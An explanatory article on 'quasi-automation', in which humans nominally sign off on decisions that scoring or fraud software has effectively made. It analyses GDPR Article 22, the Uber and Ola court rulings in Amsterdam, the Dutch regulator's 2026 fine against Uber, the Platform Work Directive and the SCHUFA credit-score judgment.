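# Quasi-automation: when a person formally decides but a machine's output settles the outcome

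## What quasi-automation is, and why a rule about "solely automated" decisions invites it

In quasi-automation, a person formally makes a decision that a machine's output has, in practice, already settled. For example, a clerk in a housing office might handle applications for emergency rent support that a program has already scored from 0 to 100. Her screen shows each score, a green or red bar and a button marked "confirm". She has forty files to clear before lunch, nobody has taught her how the program calculates the score, and she must justify every departure from it in writing to her supervisor. She clicks "confirm", and the refusal letter goes out under her name. If the applicant asks who turned him down, the office can truthfully say that an employee did.

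Ben Wagner coined the term quasi-automation in *Liable, but Not in Control* (2019), defining it as the use of people as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise automated system. Rubber-stamping here means confirming the system's output without an assessment that could have changed it.

Quasi-automation differs from both full automation and decision support. In full automation, someone applies for a loan online and an algorithm accepts or rejects the application without anyone looking at it. In decision support, a loan officer considers the algorithm's score alongside other information, such as a new job or an error in the credit file, and may well lend despite a low score. In quasi-automation, an officer formally makes the decision, but the algorithm's output settles it. This can be hard to distinguish from decision support, since the same officer might rubber-stamp forty files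 on a Monday and properly decide five on a quiet Friday. The label therefore describes how people use a system, which depends only partly on the system's design.

Wagner traces the belief that a person in the process makes it safer to engineering. In 1951 Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better, and suggested that only humans had judgment. Later engineers concluded that an operator should stay "in the loop", meaning in a position to steer or stop the machine. Human rights bodies took up the idea, including the Council of Europe in a study written by Wagner, which held that discretion cannot be automated. Wagner objects that legal rules built on this idea assume the person in the loop will actually check the result. The assumption fails if the person has neither the time nor the training to do so, and Wagner calls what remains a "human fig-leaf".

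### Article 22, step by step

The central rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions, which applies when there is a decision about the person, the decision is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects for the person or affects them "similarly significantly". Automated processing may include profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health or reliability.

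The fullest official account of these conditions is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, last revised in February 2018) from the Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities. The Working Party counted cancelling a contract, denying child or housing benefit and refusing to admit someone to a country as decisions with legal effects. Decisions about credit, jobs, health care or university places could be similarly significant. Most targeted advertising would fall below the threshold, although the Working Party thought that repeatedly advertising high-interest loans to someone known to be in financial trouble might reach it. The rent-support decision in the example clearly has the necessary effects, so whether the rule applies depends on whether the decision was "solely" automated.

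Although Article 22 speaks of a "right", the Working Party read it as a general prohibition, which protects people whether or not they invoke it. Its main argument came from Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, which lists situations in which solely automated decisions "should be allowed". That wording would make little sense if such decisions were allowed anyway. On this view, an organisation has to find an exception before it switches the system on.

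There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. The Working Party read "necessary" strictly, so the contract exception fails if a less intrusive method would be effective. But it accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need a machine to sift out the irrelevant ones. The conditions are tighter for sensitive data, such as data on health or religious belief, where the organisation needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

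Even when an exception applies, the organisation must make sure the person has safeguards. If it relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a statute, the statute itself must contain the safeguards. The Working Party wanted the human intervention to come from someone with the authority and capability to change the decision, who should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person has supplied.

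The controller, the organisation that determines why and how personal data are processed, also has duties to inform people about solely automated decisions of the Article 22 kind. It must disclose that such decision-making exists, give meaningful information about the logic involved, and explain the significance and likely consequences for the person. Articles 13 and 14 require it to do this on its own initiative, and Article 15 requires it to do so when someone asks. The controller need not hand over the algorithm. In the Working Party's example, a lender that rejects an application on a credit score must be able to explain the score and its rationale, even if a credit reference agency calculated it. People who ask under Article 15 should also learn which factors went into the process and roughly how much weight each carries, in enough detail to help them challenge the result.

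### What an organisation escapes when its decision counts as human

Nearly all of this stops applying if a person decides. The organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions, only an ordinary lawful basis for using the data. For a company, that basis can be its own "legitimate interests", once it has weighed them against the interests and rights of the people concerned. The Working Party ruled that basis out for decisions covered by Article 22. So a lender that can show neither contractual necessity nor explicit consent, and has no statute authorising the decision, may not let its algorithm reject applicants, but it may let the algorithm advise an employee who rejects them.

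The specific information duties also stop applying. The Working Party called it good practice to explain the logic of a system that falls outside Article 22. A controller must still tell people enough to make the processing fair, but that requirement is much vaguer. When Wagner wrote, scholars were still arguing about whether the GDPR contains a "right to explanation" and what it would amount to. Wagner pointed out that any such right attaches only to automated decisions, so a company could conceivably avoid it by placing a human in the loop.

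The oddest loss is the right to human intervention. When a machine alone refuses someone under the contract or consent exceptions, that person can demand a reviewer who has real authority and will listen to new arguments. If a clerk confirms the machine's refusal, the person has no such right under Article 22, because in law a human has already been involved. A few seconds of nominal review before the decision thus replace a proper review after it. This saves the organisation time, since confirming a score takes almost none and hearing an applicant's objections can take an afternoon.

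People still have some protection. They can see the data that went into a profile and the category it placed them in, correct errors in both, and in some circumstances object to profiling altogether. But these rights concern the data, and none of them guarantees that anyone will look at the decision again.

Wagner concluded that companies can try to evade the limits on automation by adding people to it, and that the rules for full automation should therefore extend to quasi-automation. The first claim is a good argument about incentives, but Wagner documented no company that had hired reviewers to stay outside Article 22, and the incentive is weaker for a firm that already has its customers' explicit consent. Quasi-automation can also arise without any intent to evade the rules. An office may begin with careful reviewers and a modest caseload, then double the caseload without adding staff.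 The review becomes less careful although nobody decided that it should, and the legal classification on the office's forms stays the same.

### The guidance against token reviewers

The Working Party tried to close this loophole by interpretation. It wrote that a controller "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. For human involvement to count, the controller must ensure that the oversight is meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Controllers should also use the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing to record how far people are involved and at what stage.

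The clerk in the housing office would probably fail this test. She has some authority, but she must write a memo each time she uses it. She probably lacks the competence to second-guess a score that nobody has explained to her, and she looks at nothing else. Her refusals would then be solely automated decisions even though she signs them, and the office would need a statute or another exception to justify them.

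Wagner quotes the version of October 2017, under which reviewers should consider "all the available input and output data". In the final text of February 2018, this became "all the relevant data". The new phrase could require more of reviewers, because a fact that the machine never received may be highly relevant. But it also lets a controller argue that its reviewers did not need to see the inputs. Wagner built on the earlier passage to propose seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation, including the reviewer's time and qualifications.

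The European Data Protection Board replaced the Working Party in May 2018 and endorsed the guidelines at its first meeting. They remain advice that courts need not follow, and their force depends on Article 22, which may change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, criticised the proposal for moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed a common position on 21 October 2026, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Four days later the European Parliament still had no position, as Rijo reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie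 re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), so the proposal was not yet law at that point.

### Why the question stays one of fact

Under the Working Party's guidance, whether a decision is solely automated for the purposes of Article 22 depends on what the human intervention consists of, which an organisation chart or a signature cannot establish. Short official summaries can make the rule look simpler than it is. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, tells the public that processing is automated where it happens "without human intervention". A reader could fairly infer that any human intervention means the decision is not solely automated.

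The guidance also contains two tests that can lead to different conclusions. The first is whether the reviewer could have changed the decision, and the second is whether the reviewer actually influenced the result. An official who has full authority to overrule a score and understands it well, but has not overruled one in two years, passes the first test and may fail the second.

How often she agrees with the score does not show whether she is making the decision herself, either. If a score is right in 97 cases out of 100, a conscientious reviewer will confirm about 97. A colleague who confirms everything without reading will confirm all 100, including the three errors, so their rates of agreement are almost the same. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to know what each of them looked at, how long they took, and what happened in the cases where they hesitated.

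The organisation holds nearly all of that evidence. It keeps the logs, writes the instructions to staff and drafts its own impact assessment. The applicant has only a letter with a name at the bottom. He could use the information duties for automated decisions to find out how the refusal came about, but those duties apply only if the decision was automated, which is what he needs to prove. The guidelines do not resolve this circularity.

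### Apparent and actual involvement

Lawyers usually ask whether a human is in the loop. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) also ask whether a human appears to be in the loop. They count a person as actually in the loop only if that person has meaningful discretion over particular cases, from moving a case up the queue to overriding the machine. The people who wrote the software do not count, however much their choices shaped it. The two questions give four combinations of actual and apparent human involvement.

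| | A human actually decides | No human actually decides |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to decide** | Manifest humanity: a doctor reads a scan with the help of imaging software | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk delivers a result that she cannot alter |
| **No human appears to decide** | Faux automation: hidden workers do what customers take to be a machine's work | Full automation: an openly automatic process, such as a lottery |

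A skeuomorph is a design feature that no longer has a function but is kept as decoration, like the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues apply the word to people. In their example, a clerk at an American motor vehicle office turns a driver away because his insurance card is on his phone and the rules require a paper one. Since he is dealing with a person, the driver has reason to hope that a good argument, or enough distress, might help. The clerk shrugs and explains that she has no authority to make exceptions. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this a bait-and-switch, because the person at the counter soothes the applicant's worries but offers no recourse.

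They identify this category with Wagner's quasi-automation, though the fit is loose. Their category also includes chatbots that pass for people, where nobody signs anything. And the motor vehicle clerk may be applying a rule that officials wrote long before the office had computers. If her case counts, quasi-automation is as old as bureaucracy. A score mostly adds opacity. The driver can read the rule about paper cards and campaign against it (Connecticut has since relaxed its version), but a rejected borrower often cannot learn what the score measured.

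Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that giving a human a nominal role is not always deceptive. Many people would want a doctor to deliver a grave prognosis in person, even if a machine had worked it out. That is a reason to have a person present for the news, but it has no bearing on who should make the prediction. They also concede that their table omits differences of degree. People can be more or less involved, and an applicant may know that there is a reviewer but misjudge what the reviewer can do.

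In the reverse case, faux automation, people do work that is presented as a machine's. It is common because full automation is hard to build. The app Expensify was supposed to read receipts automatically, and users whose receipts held private details were dismayed to learn that it sent handwritten ones to contract workers. In 2018 Google demonstrated its telephone assistant Duplex as a machine that could book appointments in a convincingly human voice. The company later admitted that a human had started about a quarter of the calls, and that people had stepped in on about 15 per cent of the rest.

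Hidden workers cause a different problem from powerless clerks, because users mistake a human decision for a machine's rather than the reverse. Users blame the algorithm for a mistake that a badly paid, hurried person made and that a better algorithm might have prevented. If those workers really do decide, the decision is not solely automated, so customers who believe a machine judged them would have no claim under Article 22.

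The remedy depends on what people want from the process. If they would be content with a machine, Brennan-Marquez and colleagues suggest making the automation visible, as laws requiring chatbots to identify themselves do. If they want human judgment, someone has to restore it, which is expensive, runs against the interests of whoever automated the process, and starts new disputes about where the person belongs in it. The housing office could remove the clerk and accept the duties that come with automated decisions, or it could give her the time, training and authority to disagree with the score. Either course costs money, and leaving her role unchanged will stay cheaper as long as nobody outside the office can establish what she actually does.

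## Uber and Ola: did staff decide to remove the drivers?

Uber sent four drivers messages saying it had closed their accounts for fraud. It called the decision final, and the drivers lost an important source of income. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European head office, with support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union. They argued that software had dismissed them without any employee playing a meaningful part, which would bring the decisions under Article 22. Uber replied that its employees had made the decisions.

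The drivers had only the messages, not Uber's records. The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account in March 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it for three of the four drivers in April 2023. Uber described essentially the same process both times, but the appeal judges wanted more proof that its staff had really made the decisions.

### Two employees in Kraków

According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the appeal by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, a program called ERAF first checked drivers' data against dozens of rules for signs of fraud. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) gives the example of a driver who repeatedly cancels rides within a short time, which may suggest what Uber called "cancellation fraud". When a driver's data matched such a pattern, the program sent a signal to Uber's Risk team in Kraków, Poland.

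An employee on that team then investigated. *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, by the Dutch law firm De Clercq, reports that Uber said the team used internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience to confirm or rule out fraud. The protocols required employees to analyse facts beyond those the software had supplied. Uber would deactivate the account only if two team members agreed.

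If the team worked like this, it used the software as decision support. Either reviewer could save the driver's account by disagreeing, both specialised in fraud, and both had to consider evidence beyond the software's signal. Suppose a driver cancels six airport pick-ups in an hour because the app keeps sending him to a terminal that the police have closed. A reviewer who only confirms the six cancellations that the software registered will miss the explanation, which checking the location data or telephoning the driver would probably reveal.

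Uber's description covered what the reviewers were supposed to do, but did not establish how many signals they handled in a day, how long they spent on each or how often they cleared a driver. Requiring two people to agree is also a weaker safeguard if they don't judge independently. If the second reviewer sees the same screen and knows that the first has already agreed, the second approval may add very little.

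### Three rulings in early 2021

The District Court ruled on the four drivers on 11 March 2021, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, an entry in a database of labour rulings. The court found that the deactivations were not solely automated because they had followed "meaningful human intervention".

The court based this conclusion on Uber's description of its process, not on an inspection of the Risk team's work. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* (2021) that Dutch civil procedure treats a statement as proven if the opposing party does not contest it. The drivers did not contest Uber's description, so the court took it as fact. Because the court did not count the decisions as automated, it then refused the drivers' request for information about the logic of the fraud software, which might have helped them challenge that description.

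The drivers argued that no human played a meaningful part, but they did not specifically challenge Uber's account. Doing so might have led the court to ask for evidence, though it is hard to say what the challenge would have contained, since the drivers had never seen the protocols or met the reviewers. Even independent experts took Uber's description at face value. Gellert and colleagues called the case "clear-cut" because a whole team had taken the decisions, although they also mentioned the guidance on rubber-stamping.

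Two weeks earlier, on 24 February, the same court had reached the opposite result in a separate case about six other drivers. Uber did not appear, so the court gave a default judgment, ruling without hearing a defence. ITV's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) reports that the court found the dismissals were "based solely on automated processing". The court ordered Uber to restore the accounts within a week or pay €5,000 a day, and to pay the drivers more than €100,000 in compensation, according to Brave New Europe's *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing*.

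Uber said it had learned of that case only in April, and blamed the union's lawyers for not following the proper procedure. The trade publication UNLEASH (2021) reported that Uber also insisted it never deactivated an account without a human examining the algorithm's decision. The February default judgment is poor evidence of how Uber worked, because the drivers' version stood in Uber's absence. Uber's version stood in the March ruling because the drivers did not contest it, so that ruling did not test what the reviewers actually did either.

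The third ruling, also from 11 March, concerned Ola, a ride-hailing company similar to Uber. Ola's system automatically deducted money from drivers' earnings when it classified a ride as invalid. The dispute was over whether the deductions significantly affected drivers, and the court held that they did because they changed what Ola owed drivers under their agreement. It ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and the role each played, so that drivers could check whether the deductions were correct. As far as Gellert and colleagues knew, this was the first time a European court had recognised a right under the GDPR to an explanation of an automated decision.

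A driver who lost part of a fare could therefore demand an explanation, while drivers who had lost their accounts could not. Drivers also could not demand one for Ola's other systems, including the one that assigned trips, because they had not shown that these systems affected them seriously enough. A parallel case about how Uber matched drivers with passengers failed for the same reason. The Court of Appeal later took a broader view, and Biber lists ride assignment, price calculation and fraud probability scores among the processes that the court treated as automated decisions.

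### What the Court of Appeal found missing

The Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023. It began with Uber's privacy statement, in which Uber told users that it made automated decisions when it deactivated people it had identified as fraudulent. This was hard to reconcile with Uber's claim in court that employees made those decisions. The judges also found that the software profiled drivers. The messages to three of the drivers were general and did not mention any specific conduct.

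These points counted against Uber, but they did not show that its reviewers were rubber-stamping. Lawyers often write privacy statements to cover everything a company might do. The profiling showed only that a machine had taken the first step, and Uber accepted that it had. A vague letter can follow a careful investigation, particularly if the company doesn't want fraudsters to learn how it catches them. It is also what one would expect if nobody had formed a view of what the driver had done.

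Uber's larger problem was the lack of evidence about its reviewers. According to BDK Advokati, the company did not explain how they had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures of cases in which Uber had temporarily blocked a driver, the Risk team had then contacted the driver, and their conversation had decided whether the account stayed closed. Uber had not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The three deactivations were therefore solely automated and infringed Article 22.

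The judges also took into account that the Risk team was based in Kraków. That seems a weak reason, because an employee in Poland can read a trip record as well as one in London. But the distance may have made reviewers and drivers less likely to speak to each other.

The judges ruled that Uber had not proved its review was more than a symbolic act, but later accounts often report this as a finding about how the reviewers behaved. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU, says the court found that the review was nothing more than a symbolic act. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), by Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions, says much the same. Uber would still have lost if two reviewers had spent an afternoon on each driver but it couldn't prove they had, so the ruling is weaker evidence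 of how reviewers behave than these accounts suggest.

WageIndicator's summary of the appeal can also mislead readers about the ruling, because it ends by stating that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, which was the District Court's conclusion in 2021. WageIndicator lists the ruling as ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796, while Biber cites it as ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793.

### The driver whom Uber interviewed

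The Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion about the fourth driver, listed as plaintiff 3. Uber said it had held a personal interview with this driver before deactivating the account, and nobody disputed this. The court found this enough to make actual human intervention "sufficiently plausible". The message to this driver had also described the behaviour that led Uber to close the account.

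An interview is useful evidence because the driver knows whether it took place, which makes it hard for Uber to invent one. It also gives the reviewer a chance to learn information the software did not have, such as why the airport pick-ups did not happen.

But an interview does not prove that the reviewer listened. Uber could have decided beforehand and used the conversation to announce the result. In BDK Advokati's account, the court based its conclusion on the interview having taken place, with no mention of what anyone said. The lack of an interview does not prove that the review was careless either, since a reviewer who studies a month of trip records without calling the driver may judge the case more carefully than one who reads questions from a script.

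It is also odd that the Court of Appeal treated an interview as a sign that the decision was not automated, because Article 22(3) lists the chance to express one's point of view as a safeguard for automated decisions. A company that wants to stay outside Article 22 might therefore start telephoning drivers, which would do little for them unless the calls could change the outcome.

### Who has to prove that a human decided?

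In Dutch civil procedure, the party that relies on a fact ordinarily has to prove it, although a court may depart from this rule if fairness requires. Applied strictly, the rule would make drivers prove that nobody in the Kraków office had meaningfully considered their cases, which is nearly impossible for an outsider. After the 2021 rulings, the unions objected that the court had placed too much of the burden of proof on workers, the news site Pitane Blue reported.

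The 2023 ruling eased that burden. One question in lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a law blog hosted by Leiden University, is whether one of that day's Uber rulings partly reversed the burden of proof. A narrower reading is that the drivers still had to make the allegation, but Uber had to answer it with more than a description of its procedures. Dutch courts can expect a fuller answer from a party that holds the relevant information. If the answer is not detailed enough, the allegation stands without any formal reversal of the burden of proof.

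The two readings have much the same practical result. In 2021 Uber could win with an uncontested account of its process. In 2023 it needed evidence connected to the individual driver, which it had for only one of the four.

There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the company. The GDPR already requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they process data lawfully and fairly. The company can also produce the evidence far more easily than the driver can. It could keep a short note of what each reviewer looked at and count how many fraud signals the team dismissed. A driver would have to sue for the same facts, and in 2021 a lawsuit did not produce them.

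Under this arrangement, a company whose reviewers are careful but write nothing down may lose to a driver who really did commit fraud, though it can start keeping notes. A harder problem is that a company can produce the right paperwork without improving its review. If courts look for a note from each reviewer, software can supply a standard paragraph for the reviewer to approve. The share of drivers that reviewers clear is harder to fake. If a team had cleared a fifth of the drivers sent to it, that would have shown that its review made a difference. A low share could mean either that the review made little difference or that the software was accurate.

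### The explanation Uber owed, and the one it gave

Because the three deactivations were solely automated, the drivers concerned were entitled to an explanation. Uber argued that disclosing its fraud checks would reveal trade secrets and help people evade the checks. The court held that neither argument justified withholding all the information. It ordered Uber to disclose the factors used in the process and their weight at an aggregate level, so that the drivers could understand why they had lost their accounts.

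The fourth driver got no such order, because Uber's interview meant that the decision did not count as solely automated. In all three rulings on Uber and Ola that day, the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) criticises this interpretation in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), arguing that the GDPR's wording allows a broader reading, under which the right could also cover decisions that an algorithm only helped a person to take. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority had granted a request for an explanation of such a decision.

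The reviewer's role matters more under the Dutch reading, because a company that proves human involvement also avoids the duty to explain its algorithm. Under the Austrian reading, the company might still have to explain it, and would have less reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do. Metikoš's approach also seems fairer to the interviewed driver, since a fraud score may have influenced that decision as much as it did the other three.

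On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that Uber, in its first attempt to comply, had not properly explained the decisions about two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. According to the ADCU, whose members had brought the case, Uber had supplied more information about the human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling. It had also argued again that the decisions were not automated, an argument the Court of Appeal had already rejected.

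The judge ordered Uber to pay penalties that had reached €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. She wrote that Uber might be withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business and revenue model. Uber could have satisfied the order, since the court considered its explanation to a third driver sufficient, as Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports.

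### The 2026 fine: deactivations without any reviewer

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that it was the second-largest penalty so far under European privacy law. The fine concerns the same article of the GDPR, but not the review in Kraków.

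The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained on behalf of Uber drivers to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The AP, the CNIL's Dutch counterpart, took over because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, reports 171 complainants and dates the conduct to between 2018 and 2022.

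The AP objected to Uber's systems temporarily deactivating drivers' accounts when they detected suspected fraud. It also objected to the systems deactivating accounts over low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports the AP's view that these were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

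This was therefore a case of full automation, because the AP found no person whose involvement it needed to assess. The Court of Appeal, by contrast, had to ask whether people who were supposedly involved had really decided. The two conclusions about fraud are consistent because they concern different steps. Software could block a driver at once, and two employees could later decide whether to make the exclusion permanent. A company that describes only the second step can truthfully say that humans make the final decision, even though the driver has been unable to earn through the app since the first step.

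The fine raises a question about Uber's claim in 2021 that a human examined every deactivation. The AP's findings cover that year and include permanent deactivations that no human had examined. Uber may have meant only final decisions about fraud, which were the subject of the lawsuits at the time, but its assurance covered every deactivation.

Uber considers the fine out of proportion. It said that 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The number is small for such a large fine, but it covers only one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total for automated suspensions, so outsiders cannot compare the fine with the number of drivers affected.

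Uber also said that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. That statement doesn't cover temporary suspensions, although Uber has stopped the violations, according to the EDPB's summary. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final decision by 8 October 2026.

The AP could also investigate for itself, whereas the drivers in 2021 had depended on Uber's description. But its decision came about six years after the first complaint, so a driver who needs an account back quickly would still have to go to court.

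Another case may test decisions in which Uber gives humans no role. A foundation alleges in a collective action that Uber automatically sets drivers' pay and decides who is offered which ride, in breach of Article 22, according to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons. The foundation cites an early estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48 per cent of drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

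### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU has since adopted a more specific rule for this kind of work in Directive 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive. The directive applies to companies that organise work through apps or websites, and its rules on algorithms protect the self-employed as well as employees. Article 10(5) requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally harmful to the worker.

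This rule is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it has no exceptions. A platform could not argue that it needed automatic deactivations to perform its contracts. Article 10(5) also covers suspensions, so a platform could no longer let software block a driver first and have an employee review the case afterwards. A platform that wants to block drivers as soon as its software detects fraud, even at night, will need someone on duty.

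The directive is less specific about what the human has to do. On a literal reading, two employees who approve every signal without looking at it have taken a decision. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them, and the directive protects those staff from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. But these requirements apply to the people who oversee the systems and evaluate their effects, and the text does not expressly extend them to everyone who signs a termination. A court could still require more than a signature by reading them into Article 10(5) or by borrowing the GDPR's distinction between meaningful and token involvement.

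Its rules on explanations may help drivers more. Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of decisions that an automated system has taken *or supported*. If a platform uses such a system to help restrict, suspend or terminate an account, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can discuss the decision with a contact person who has the competence, training and authority for the role. The worker can also ask the platform to review the decision, and the platform must reply with adequate reasons within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, offer compensation.

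With these rights, all four drivers could have demanded reasons without first proving that no human had decided, and the fourth would have kept the right to an explanation despite being interviewed by Uber. The reasons might have shown whether the reviewers had considered anything beyond the software's signal. A driver would still need evidence to prove rubber-stamping, but the reasons would provide something specific to contest.

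Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Where a government is late, a driver still has to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing national law, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. The directive also covers only work performed in the EU, so a London driver removed by Uber today could not use it, even though Uber's European head office is in Amsterdam.

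In 2023, when the directive was still a proposal, James Farrar, the ADCU's general secretary, predicted that it would be "a pointless paper tiger" unless governments took enforcement seriously. He had reason to be sceptical, because Uber had just failed to comply with a court order to explain itself. Under the directive, the first check on a termination will usually be the platform's written reasons, and a driver who doubts them may again have to go to court to find out what the reviewer did.

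## SCHUFA: a credit score that settles the bank's decision

In July 2018 a woman in Germany applied for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank's EasyCredit service. The bank asked SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit agency, how likely she was to repay. Its software returned a score of 85.96 per cent, which on its face meant that about 86 in 100 comparable borrowers would repay. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA's database held no negative entries about her payments, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

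She asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but would not reveal which factors it had used or how much each counted, because it regarded them as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner sided with SCHUFA in June 2020. The woman challenged the commissioner's decision in the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

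According to Noguera (2024), in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan. Companies had assumed that this kind of human involvement kept them outside Article 22. On that assumption, the applicant would have had to prove, as Uber's drivers tried to, that the employee had merely rubber-stamped the score. The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score and a lender "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court did not examine what the employee had done.

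### How the score became the decision

The GDPR does not define "decision". In the full judgment, published with Noguera's note, the judges read the word broadly because Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects, and Recital 71 says a decision "may include a measure". They concluded that the result of a creditworthiness calculation could be a decision. They readily found that it was solely automated, since SCHUFA's software produced the score.

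The score's significant effect on people was harder to explain, because a score affects nobody until someone acts on it. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. They therefore held that the score played a "determining role" and that calculating it was itself a decision.

If the bank's refusal counts as the decision, a court has to ask whether the bank's employee took a meaningful part in it. If the score counts as the decision, that question doesn't arise, because nobody at SCHUFA worked the score out by hand. The bank's employee then matters only because her choices affect how closely refusals follow scores. A court could assess that from the bank's lending record without finding out how long she spent on each file.

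The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, and the score was mere preparation for it, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank might have to do so but generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. Lenders and agencies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

This is a convincing argument for making SCHUFA explain its scores. It is a weaker reason to apply the rest of Article 22 to SCHUFA, since requiring SCHUFA to give the bank an explanation it could pass on would have closed the same gap. But the GDPR does not spell out such a requirement, and the judges had to work with the existing text.

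### What the maker of the score has to do

The judgment also confirmed the Article 29 Working Party's view that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needs one of the three exceptions for every score that settles whether someone gets a contract. The contract exception fits badly, because the applicant wants a contract with the bank, not with SCHUFA. Explicit consent is possible, but it must be freely given, and few people can refuse a credit check and still get a loan.

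The remaining possible legal basis was a statute, Paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act. But it regulated the use of scores, and the Wiesbaden court doubted that it could authorise their calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but warned that SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition if the statute was incompatible with EU law.

The German legislature responded with a new rule, Paragraph 37a, which was due to take effect on 20 November 2026. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, supported the aim of giving companies legal certainty after the judgment. But in February it complained that the draft still provided none, and objected to a complete ban on using address data.

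A statute of this kind must give applicants at least the safeguards listed in Article 22(3), including human intervention. These safeguards are limited at a credit agency, because a SCHUFA employee can correct a wrong entry or recalculate a score but cannot make a bank lend. An applicant who has a low score for sound statistical reasons but has just inherited a house needs to persuade the bank. Article 22(3) requires the bank to hear the applicant only if the bank's own refusal was solely automated, which the Court of Justice did not decide. The same rejected application can therefore involve an automated decision by the agency and a human decision by the bank.

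### How strong is "strongly"?

The English wording may make the test sound easier to meet than it is. The parties argued the case in German, and the German term, *maßgeblich*, is closer to "decisive". A friend's advice, for example, can strongly influence which flat someone rents without deciding it.

Neither word has a numerical threshold. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly relies on the score in the required way. The judgment gives little guidance about a bank that refuses 70 and lends to the other 30 because an officer has looked at their savings. In *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Hoffmann (2023) welcomed the judgment for closing a gap in protection but noted that it left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it.

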